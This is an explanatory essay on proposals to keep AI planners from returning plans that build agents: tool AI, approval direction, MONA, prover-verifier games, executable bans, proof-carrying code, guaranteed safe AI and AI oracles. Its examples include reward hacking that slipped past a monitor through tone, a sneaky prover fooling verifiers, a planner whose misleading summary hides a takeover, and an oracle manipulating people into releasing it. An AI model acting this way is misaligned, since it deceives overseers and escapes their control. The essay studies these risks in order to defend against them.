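# Proposals for keeping AI planners from producing plans that build agents

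## Accepting only plans that people can read and check

A planner is an AI system that takes a request and returns the plan it expects to meet that request best. The plan may be a set of instructions, a design or a program. An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal and would act differently if those effects changed. Even a planner with no goals of its own can return an agent-constructing plan, in which some step creates or starts an agent that then pursues the requested goal by itself. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, from limiting what a plan may contain to testing what it builds.

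The oldest of these proposals requires a competent person to understand each step of a plan, and the effect that step should have, before anyone carries the plan out. The planner can still find an agent-constructing plan, and whether that person accepts it depends on what they can foresee and on who or what supplies the explanation they rely on.

### Tool AI and its critics

The best-known early form of this proposal appears in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). It explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He thought a "tool" would be safer. Both agent and tool start by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a fixed data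 set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows the user A, the intermediate outcomes that A would probably cause, and other actions that score well on P.

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change a setting and see another. He argued that most software calculates what to do separately from doing it, so programmers can leave out the second step and write a good display instead. He saw no reason to expect such a system to deceive users, because no part of it chooses what to display in order to maximize something. If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it and explain why.

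All of this concerns what the software does once it has found A, the action that maximizes P. It doesn't restrict what A can be. If A is starting a program that maximizes P, a tool in Karnofsky's sense shows that action at the top of the screen, with the likely outcomes underneath, and the user has to decide whether to take it.

Part of *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, is about how a tool would present its plans to people. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and reports the best one. Yudkowsky argued that the reporting is far from trivial. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn, the explanation is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves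 that the protein will fold as claimed.

One could also tell the planner to optimize for being understood. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample that came from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner answers that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this report is almost certainly right. The patient despairs and takes their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Scoring the planner on whether the reader ends up with accurate beliefs does not rule out this answer, and scoring it only on how good the outcome is allows a false explanation as long as acting on it leads to that outcome.

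Yudkowsky gave another example that bears on plans that build things. Researchers took about thirty years to show that any position of the Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most twenty moves, and they did it by writing a program and running it on a cluster of computers. Yudkowsky argued that a planner must be able to write its own code to outdo people at this sort of problem. The cube program is harmless and is not an agent, but a reviewer who expects good plans to contain programs only rarely, and treats programs as suspicious, will be wrong most of the time.

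In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong mainly criticizes reliance on a plan's summary. He points out that an efficient plan for a large goal is a list of specific instructions, such as to implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory, and send this email to a politician. Nobody can tell the outcome from such a list, so the reader depends on the planner's summary, and the designers need a criterion for a good summary. If the criterion is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, a plan that changes those people so that they agree scores perfectly. In Armstrong's example, the planner turns itself into an agent that takes over the world and rewires human minds to agree, while the summary it gives the reader is that everyone will be cured and get a pony. The criterion meant to screen out bad plans therefore gives a top score to one that builds an agent.

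People also cannot fix the criterion by comparing summaries and picking the better ones, because they do not know what the summaries describe. Training on toy problems gives no guarantee for plans that affect the whole future. Armstrong thought spot checks were the best available option but a weak security measure.

He also argued that the ranking favours plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late, because people stop a plan when they see it going wrong, and a plan that would be stopped halfway achieves little and scores badly. He added that the resources available for any goal include a superintelligent AI, so instructions such as creating an AI with suitable motivations will come near the top of every list.

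In the comments under the post, one reader objected that Karnofsky had in mind a transparent system, whose inferences people could follow, while Armstrong had assumed an opaque one. A longer exchange there reached the central question of whether the planner scores a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out or by what will happen once someone has read it. A misleading summary raises the score only in the second case. The worry about deception is therefore much weaker if designers can build the first kind of planner and can tell that they have. But that kind of planner could still recommend creating an AI, because that plan scores well on its execution alone, without any deception.

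### Readable steps and foreseeable effects

A reader can understand every word of a plan and still have no idea what will follow from it. Suppose the manager of a shop asks a planner how to keep the shelves full, and the planner finds four plans. The values are invented sums of money.

| Plan | What people do | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | A clerk places the orders on a written list | 10,000 |
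| B | Staff count the stock every evening, and a clerk orders what is low | 14,000 |
| C | The shop runs a simple program, supplied with the plan, that orders what is low by a fixed rule and sends at most 50 orders | 20,000 |
| D | The shop hires a programmer to write a program that finds its own ways to keep the shelves full, then starts it | 60,000 |

The program in Plan D is an agent. The plan takes a minute to read and its instructions are all clear, but its effects depend on code that nobody has written yet.

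Plan D is hard to check for a different reason than Deep Blue's pawn move. The reason for the pawn move exists as a search tree too large for anyone to read, though a patient team with good software could at least sample it. In Plan D, the part that determines the effect doesn't exist until after the plan is approved. People then write and start the program, which selects actions in circumstances the reviewer did not know about. For the last step, a reviewer who must write down each step's expected effect can say only that the program will pursue the goal by means not yet determined.

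If the rule requires only that people can read the steps, Plan D passes. Perversely, it may well pass more easily than a forty-page plan that does the same work by hand. Any limit on a plan's length or complexity rewards the planner for handing the difficult part to an agent. A rule that requires foreseeable effects would exclude Plan D, but it would also exclude many ordinary steps. Anyone who hires a builder relies on choices the builder has not made yet, and reviewers accept this because they have long experience of builders and know roughly how they go wrong. How foreseeable a step is depends partly on such experience, and reviewers have none with a newly invented program.

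A planner could fill in the missing entry with a prediction of what the finished program will do, but the reviewer could not check that prediction by reading more closely.

### Approval in place of results

Karnofsky's tool ranks actions by their predicted effect on P, and a person judges them at the end. Paul Christiano moved that judgement into the ranking. In *Approval directed agents* (2014) he describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later note, calls this quantity V(a), the extent to which the operator would on reflection think that action *a* was good.

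Christiano acknowledges that this limits Arthur's performance. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions cannot exceed the lesser of their abilities. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano's remedies all strengthen Hugh. Because Hugh's rating is hypothetical, he can have hours for each decision, with assistants and powerful computers. He can rate small internal choices, such as which branch of the game tree to explore next, and a system made of many such choices can play much better than he does. He can also use Arthur's help to oversee a more capable successor.

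Christiano expected this approach to produce a system that fails mildly. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work and people notice, whereas a system with a wrong goal works against its users and has reason to hide it.

A goal-directed planner rates the step of starting a program to pursue the goal by whatever the program will eventually achieve, including by methods that would never have occurred to Hugh. Arthur rates it by how highly Hugh would rate it after thinking it over, and a sensible Hugh would give it a low rating if he could not tell what the program will do. The arrangement does not forbid building agents, however. The successor is an agent, and Hugh may approve of it.

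Much then depends on how Hugh rates what he is unsure about. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so he crosses. Hugh has to rate overcautious choices only slightly below the best action and disastrous ones far below it. If he rates needless waiting at 0.995, for example, and a collapse at 0, Arthur waits. A reviewer who approves whichever plan is most likely to be best would approve Plan D at the same odds.

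Christiano wrote that probably the most important worry is whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might pursue that prediction as a goal. If Arthur maximizes ratings, he may also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because Hugh misunderstands them. Christiano proposes that Hugh's approval also govern Arthur's internal decisions, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of his performing it. Christiano accepts that a system built from approved parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and regards this as a strength. It looks more like a weakness if people are required to understand the plan, since someone can approve every part without understanding the whole.

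### MONA: training on one step at a time

A decade later, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method and tested it. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the system's designers would not want. It is multi-step when the system needs a combination of at least two steps to earn that reward.

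Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize the sum of present and later rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts the future. A first step that brings no immediate reward but makes a large reward possible at step three gets credit for that reward. MONA keeps only the first term of the sum and adds the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one. After the system takes a step, the overseer judges how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what comes of it. Training then maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ, the immediate reward plus this approval, so nothing that happens at later steps affects the reward for this one. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only where the overseer could see in advance why they would help.

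Almost all the benefit of starting an agent comes later, from what the agent does. Ordinary training would reward the step for all of the agent's results, while MONA rewards it according to the overseer's opinion of it. This is an inference from how MONA works, since none of the experiments involves building an agent.

Each of the three test environments gave the system a way to cheat over several steps. Two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model on two-step tasks. In the programming task, the model wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code, and its main reward for the code was the share of its own tests that the code passed. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, with a monitor overseeing this step, and then accepted or rejected the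 applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that cash flow matched the right answer in 70 percent of cases and nationality matched it in every case. The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned one point, and the episode ended when the camera detected it falling in.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA | Reward that MONA gave up |
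|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Easy tests, and code that passed them but did badly on held-out tests | Code that did better on held-out tests | Some of the measured reward |
| Loans | Decisions that used nationality without alerting the monitor | Decisions that ignored nationality | Everything above the best score possible without nationality |
| Boxes and camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box, as intended | The point for the second box |

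The loan result is the most interesting one for anyone who plans to rely on reading. The ordinarily trained model never had to mention nationality. It described the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, and doubtfully for an English one, and it learned to act on the tone. The monitor had access to all of this text and found nothing to penalize, and a careful person reading only one such summary would have found it perfectly clear. The researchers established what was happening by swapping the nationality label on otherwise identical applications, which sharply lowered the ordinarily trained model's score but hardly changed the MONA model's.

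Farquhar and colleagues also tried a seemingly more reliable form of approval. They had a frozen copy of a model finish the task after each first step and used its result as the approval. The cheating came back because the model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. Approval has to depend on whether the step seems good beforehand. If an overseer judges a program by running it and looking at the score, approval depends on the outcome again.

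The table somewhat understates how much performance MONA can lose. In all three environments, MONA missed out only on reward that nobody should have wanted, and in the programming task its real performance was better. The researchers built the environments to contain a hack and left out the opposite case, in which the surprising strategy is better. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. They think MONA would struggle to find such a move, if it found one at all. However, they prove that, with perfect optimization and approvals equal to an expert's expected results, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they thought monitoring and patching would be enough.

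MONA removes the incentive for cheating that spans several steps, but it does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. This limit matters more for plans than for agents acting in the world, because a planner that hands over a complete plan has taken only one step. To get any protection, the designers would have to split the plan and have each part approved before the planner writes the next. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Starting an agent may take only a few keystrokes, but it is a very large step when measured by its effects. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't act on tendencies that its training did not reward.

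### Whether checking is easier than producing

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the right way to give approval will often be for the overseer to predict how useful a step is without having to work out the rest of the plan. They reason that evaluating a plan is easier than generating and executing one. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree on this point. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check any output powerful enough to matter. Christiano replied the same year that checking an output is often much easier than producing it.

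Many ordinary cases support Christiano's view that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it is much easier to multiply the proposed factors of a large number than to find them. Even Yudkowsky's protein example from 2012 is less hopeless to check than it sounds, because researchers can make the protein in a laboratory and see what it does without following the reasoning behind it.

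How much of this carries over to a plan that builds an agent depends on what the planner attaches to the plan. If it attaches the complete source code of a small program with a narrow job, a good programmer can read the code, usually in less time than it took to invent. If it attaches a large trained model, people cannot read it. Plan D attaches nothing, so the reviewer would have to predict what a programmer will write and then what the program will do, which is no easier than writing the program and probably harder. Trying out the result, as one can with the protein, does not help much either, because trying out the agent means starting it.

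Yudkowsky seems to be right about Plan D. But Christiano does not need Plan D to be checkable, only for the reviewer to notice that the check has failed and refuse the plan. The dispute is then about how much is lost by refusing. Christiano himself described this loss on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can either approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or decline and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do.

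Yudkowsky claims that people can't check any plan powerful enough to matter. This is a strong claim about all possible plans, and a single plan that was both powerful and checkable would refute it. The claim that checking is "often much easier" could be true in general but wrong about the few plans that matter. Neither man's position follows from examples, and the experiments so far concern problems much smaller than the ones they have in mind.

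### What legibility cost in experiments

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement, from grade-school mathematics. The researchers, working at OpenAI, used models of the GPT-4 family, which later models have long surpassed. They first trained a model purely to get the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they became less accurate and slower. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

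The remedy was a game between two models. A small one, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A large one, the prover, is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier from scratch on a mixture of solutions that includes the latest sneaky ones. They aim for completeness, which means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can produce. Real models achieve both only approximately.

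By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained starting model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The results also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool and left the solutions hard to read.

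Encouragingly, and to the researchers' surprise, readability to a small model carried over to people. But over the rounds of the same training, the sneaky prover's mistakes became fewer and subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them. This finding comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers themselves consider flawed.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the legibility tax. Their prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text, so training it to write clearly also restricted its reasoning. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) do this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, freeze it, and then train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker system can check them. The aim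 is to keep the solver's accuracy. If the approach holds up on harder problems, answers could be made readable without making them worse.

Plans are a less favourable case because nobody has an answer key for what a program will do over the coming year. Every problem in the training set of Kirchner and colleagues had a known answer, so the researchers could always tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. A translator for plans would be the summarizer that Armstrong worried about, without the grader that kept it accurate in arithmetic. It also wouldn't make Plan D any clearer, because the text is already as clear as anyone could make it.

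## Banning programs and other executable outputs

Readability does not stop Plan D, so another proposal restricts what a plan may contain. The planner may return text for people to act on, but not programs, trained models, files that drive machinery or anything else that a machine can run.

The ban has to cover executables that people must create to carry out a plan, as well as those attached to it. A ban on attachments alone would allow Plan D, whose program people write afterwards, but block a plan that came with a finished, harmless program.

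The ban applies only to what the planner returns, so the planner can still run its own programs while it searches. It could do the Rubik's Cube calculation that Yudkowsky described and report the answer, but it could not return the program, so nobody could check the answer by rerunning the program.

### A human decision before each effect

Karnofsky's tool stops for the user's approval only once, before the first action. If that action starts a program, the program may then do thousands of things unchecked. Under the ban, people carry out every step themselves. If a clerk about to place the thirtieth order sees that the price has doubled, she can stop and ask. This protection is less demanding than the legibility rule because she doesn't have to foresee the problem when she reads the plan.

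The ban works only if the person carrying out the plan exercises real judgment. A plan could consist of a page of numbers to type into a control panel, and the typist would merely be relaying the planner's output to the machine. An organisation can also divide a plan among so many people that each sees only a harmless-looking part. Armstrong's point about selection applies here too, since the search favours plans whose steps all look fine to the people taking them.

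### Where the line blurs

Instructions can lead to a program without mentioning one. For example, a plan might tell people to "hire a contractor to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost," and the contractor might well do so by setting up an agent. A reviewer applying a ban on requested executables would catch this only by realizing what the contractor is likely to do, and the ban was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

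Ordinary prose is a harder case, because a language model with tools, such as a command line and a payment account, can carry out instructions written in English. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding programme's statement of its aims, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Taken literally, a ban on anything a machine can run now covers every plan written in English. Worse, if somebody pastes a plan with no agent in it into such a system, an agent will then carry it out, making its own choices about how to proceed.

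The only version of the ban that deals with this restricts how people use the plan, by forbidding machines from carrying out any step that a person has not decided on. A developer cannot enforce that rule by inspecting the planner's output, and users who are paid for results have an obvious reason to paste the plan into a system that will carry it out for them.

Design files raise a different difficulty, because a file can be executable even if the object it produces does nothing. The file for milling a bracket, for example, is a list of movements that the machine makes in order. A drawing of a circuit board is not executable, although the finished board may control a factory. DNA sequences are also hard to classify, since a sequence is a string of letters that a synthesis machine turns into a molecule. The ban could instead depend on whether the finished object acts by itself, whatever the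 format of the file. That would allow the bracket and block the controller, but someone would still have to judge proteins and microbes.

| What the ban forbids | Instructions to build an agent | Prose that a language model can carry out | File for a milling machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching executables | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, but a drawing is allowed |
| Attaching or requesting executables | Forbidden, if the reviewer recognizes the request | Allowed, unless the plan asks for a model to carry it out | Forbidden |
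| Letting a machine carry out steps that no person decides | People may build the agent but may not let it run by itself | Forbidden, if users comply | Forbidden, but a machinist can work from a drawing |

The ban on attaching or requesting executables, called "the plain ban" below, is probably the most workable of these. It stops the explicit cases but not the pasting of prose, which needs some other safeguard.

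### What the plain ban costs in the example

The plain ban removes plans C and D and leaves the two that involve no program. It lowers the value of the best available plan by 46,000.

Only Plan D contains an agent. Plan C includes a program that sends orders, but the program does not choose its actions for their effect on the goal. If the planner could return Plan C, the loss would shrink to the difference in value between D and C. The rest of the 46,000 is lost because the ban also excludes Plan C's program, which is not an agent.

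One can defend banning all programs on the grounds that it is a simple rule. An inspector can usually recognize a program, but telling whether it is an agent is much harder. Still, a rule that forbids spreadsheet macros along with autonomous purchasing systems will annoy people every day, and they will want exceptions. The most principled exception allows an executable that comes with a machine-checked proof of what it can do.

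### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, George Necula and Peter Lee used it to let an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, safely run code from untrusted sources. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) presented the method for untrusted programs in general.

The computer that will run the program, called the host, first publishes a safety policy. The producer then supplies the program and a formal proof that the code obeys this policy. Before running the program, the host works out from the code what must be true for the policy to hold, and checks mechanically that the proof establishes it. The host doesn't have to trust the producer or rely on an outside authority. If someone alters the program afterwards, the old proof either fails or still shows that the altered program is safe.

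Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing is strongest for proofs. Finding a proof can take years, but the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones.

Plan C shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose that its program keeps a counter *n* of the orders it has sent, starting at 0. A single instruction sends orders, the program reaches it only when *n* < 50, and every order adds 1 to *n*. Nothing else changes *n*. The claim to prove is that *n* ≤ 50 at all times:

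- At the start *n* = 0, so the claim holds.
- If the claim holds and the program sends an order, then *n* was at most 49 beforehand and is at most 50 afterwards.
- If the program does anything else, *n* stays the same.

So the program sends at most 50 orders, whatever prices or stock levels it reads. Testing could not establish this, because tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever send more than fifty orders. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem by requiring the producer to supply a proof that the program stays within the limit, and rejecting any program without a valid one. It will inevitably reject some harmless programs that lack such a proof.

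The policy also has to cover the right behavior. Appel and Felten (2001) write that Necula and Lee's early system enforced a simple policy about which memory addresses a program could read, write and execute. They showed how to specify a much wider range of policies and how to reason about whether the host meets its own obligations under the policy. In Plan C, the host includes the ordering system. If that system resends an order whenever the connection drops, the supplier will still receive sixty orders even if the program obeys its policy.

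No one can prove a comparable bound for Plan D at approval, because the check works on code and the code does not exist yet. Reviewers could let people write the program and demand a proof before anyone runs it, but they would then be approving a different plan. They could also require all the program's orders to pass through a small verified gate that closes after the fiftieth. This would cap the orders whatever program was written, but it would not limit emails, payments or copies of the program on other machines.

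With the gate in place, Plan D still builds an agent. The exemption restricts what an executable can do, but not whether it pursues a goal. An agent proven to stay under 50 orders would therefore qualify, just as a macro would.

### World model, specification and verifier

A limit on orders concerns the program's own output. Most of what people want to know about a plan concerns what happens afterwards, in the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that extend the idea of proof in that direction. A guaranteed safe system, by its definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components:

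- A **world model** describes how the system's surroundings behave, including all the system's possible future effects that bear on safety.
- A **safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that a violation cannot happen. It may also be a reliable upper bound on its probability, which one can write as

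P(violation | world model) ≤ ε.

For Plan C, a world model might describe the supplier's delivery times, the size of the storeroom and the range of daily sales. The specification could be that the storeroom never overflows. The verifier would then have to show that no combination of sales and deliveries within those ranges leads to an overflow. That result would be much more useful than a cap on orders, but harder to get.

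*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows an incomplete model of the world, and how much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. Where the modellers are unsure, they should overapproximate by allowing for more possibilities than they expect. If deliveries usually take two to four days, the model might allow anything from one to ten.

The method works best on programs that people or machines can write out as ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, includes techniques for turning what a trained model has learned into formally verified code, and notes that this also reduces capability. A physicist could program the rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not how she recognizes her mother. A planner under the exemption would lose any skills that, like recognizing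 a face, can't be written out as code.

### What a proof leaves open

The main criticism is that a proof holds only relative to a model of the world, and nobody can prove that the model is right. If the verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most ε under the model, and the model has probability δ of being wrong in some way that matters, then the probability of a violation in the real world is at most ε + δ. For example, if ε is one in a million and δ is one percent, the combined bound is about one percent. Almost all of it comes from possible errors in the model, which the verifier does not check, so a better proof would barely lower it.

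Plan C could contain many such omissions even if the proof has no mistakes. Somebody may start the program twice, and each copy will send its 50 orders. The counter may return to zero after a crash. One of the 50 orders may be for ten thousand crates, since the specification limits only the number of orders.

Writing the specification can be as hard as modelling the world. A limit such as "at most 50 orders" is easy to express in logic. Ammann's more ambitious example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. To use it, someone has to define harm formally and model the world in which the system does nothing.

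The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds this work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may leave out real attacks, and that assumptions about the trusted parts of a system may fail in use.

Proponents reply that proof moves the uncertainty to where people can work on it. Ammann expects people to rely more on the specifications and assumptions as verification grows, and wants tools that help people audit these by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with the world model and flag a mismatch, and a simpler backup controller can take over. The cybersecurity call also has people attack the components. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and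 verifies a component for six weeks, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

This is a good reply for systems with narrow, well-understood surroundings. ARIA argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a computer meet this condition, because the code's possible behaviours are bounded and can in principle all be described. It excludes fraud against staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even in a field chosen for its suitability, most of the damage comes through channels that the model leaves out.

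The surroundings of a plan that deals with suppliers, customers and officials are much harder to model. Overapproximating what people might do helps up to a point, but a model that allows them to do anything will rarely support a useful proof. *The Singapore Consensus* says that world models with formal guarantees, such as probabilistic causal models and sound abstractions of physical laws, remain challenging to construct. Neither of these two kinds of model accounts for a supplier who changes his mind.

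### ARIA's programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, backed by £59 million, was the largest attempt in these sources to put the three-part scheme into practice. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA sought users for such a gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The plan is close to the ban with an exemption for proofs, but applied to AI systems generally.

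ARIA has since given up much of that plan. It had set aside £18 million for an organisation, to be chosen by competition, to develop the machine-learning side. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that the competition would produce no winner. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

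ARIA dropped the gatekeeper applications next. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use systems might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a system that people can use without it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

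Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* (2026) quotes Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, as saying that nobody can assume advanced systems are reliable, and that, given the economic pressure, the science to establish their reliability is unlikely to arrive in time. He thought the next best option was to control and mitigate the downsides.

ARIA's programme page describes only one applied project in any detail. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. This groundwork is still far from an AI system that runs a supply chain under a proved guarantee.

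The best practical evidence comes from HACMS, an older programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. It produced formally verified vehicle software that withstood sustained attack by expert teams, including on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA. But formal verification was expensive. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years.

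AI may bring that down, and it need not be trustworthy, since a small checker can test a proof wherever it came from. The call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in which language models had to write programs and proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Those models are already old, but each task began with a finished specification, so the scores don't measure whether a model or a person can write the right one.

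Plan C's program is far smaller than seL4, and current tools could easily prove that it obeys its 50-order limit. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-quality software and hardware. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android phones to the containment of AI agents. Containing an agent is the same problem as building a gate around Plan D's program when nobody can prove anything about the program itself.

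## Allowing only short answers, proofs or probabilities

Plan D can be a few lines of English with no attachment, because people do the building. One way to prevent such a plan is to limit the planner to outputs too short to contain it. The planner then becomes an oracle, an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions, and its designers restrict each answer to an item from a list, a yes or no about a theorem, or a probability.

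### Picking from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents two such designs under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message it could send would lead people to release it from confinement, and being released gives it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can send any message will therefore send such a message.

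A low-bandwidth oracle can't write a plan that builds an agent, because it only chooses from a list of answers that people approved beforehand. Choosing from N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, so a yes or no conveys at most one bit and a choice from 32 answers at most five. Designers who want freer answers can estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than K.

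For plans that build agents, K is tiny. "Build an agent" has 14 characters, counting spaces. Each character is one of 26 letters or a space, so it carries at most log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, and the whole message takes about 67 bits. It can be this short because the reader already knows how to hire a programmer. A message that talks a guard into opening the box would presumably have to be much longer. Restricting the AI to a list of specific answers is therefore a better defence than capping the length of its answers.

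In the four-plan example, choosing from a list of all four plans lets the oracle convey two bits. Two bits are too few to describe an agent but enough to select one, and an oracle rewarded for results will choose Plan D. If people remove D from the list, three answers remain, or about 1.6 bits, and the oracle cannot put D back. The loss is smaller than under the plain ban because Plan C can stay on the list.

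By then, though, people have done most of the planning. The oracle only chooses among plans that they wrote and checked, and it could not have suggested Plan C if nobody had thought of it. Writing three plans by hand eases Armstrong's older worry, which is that a search selects for plans nobody will want to stop until it is too late. The worry returns if people have a language model draft ten thousand plans, because that is such a search, and the list is then safe only if they catch the dangerous plans when they read it.

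Rewarding the choice also takes care, because nobody can tell whether Plan B was the best without trying the others. For the similar problem of choosing a research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's pick and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick does. A business with two similar shops could do the same by trying the oracle's plan in one and a random plan from the list in the other.

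The reward must also be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current answer. An oracle with a stake in later answers could send a series of individually harmless messages that are dangerous together. Using several oracles can bring this danger back. Suppose five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten. One oracle could supply the first five bits and another the rest. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle does better by sending half of a dangerous message, because release rewards both.

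Some questions are bad for any oracle whose answers people read. For example, if the question is which plan the manager will adopt, and the manager follows the oracle's advice, any answer will turn out to be correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. Asking which plan will cost least probably qualifies, unless the staff work harder at whichever plan the oracle picks.

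### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem and needs no limit on length. Each time it answers, a random event determines whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, the answer goes instead to an automatic system, which later compares it with what happened and gives the reward. Because the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating them.

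Let F be the quantity people want to know, *o* the oracle's answer, and I a number that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is

R = −I × (F − *o*)².

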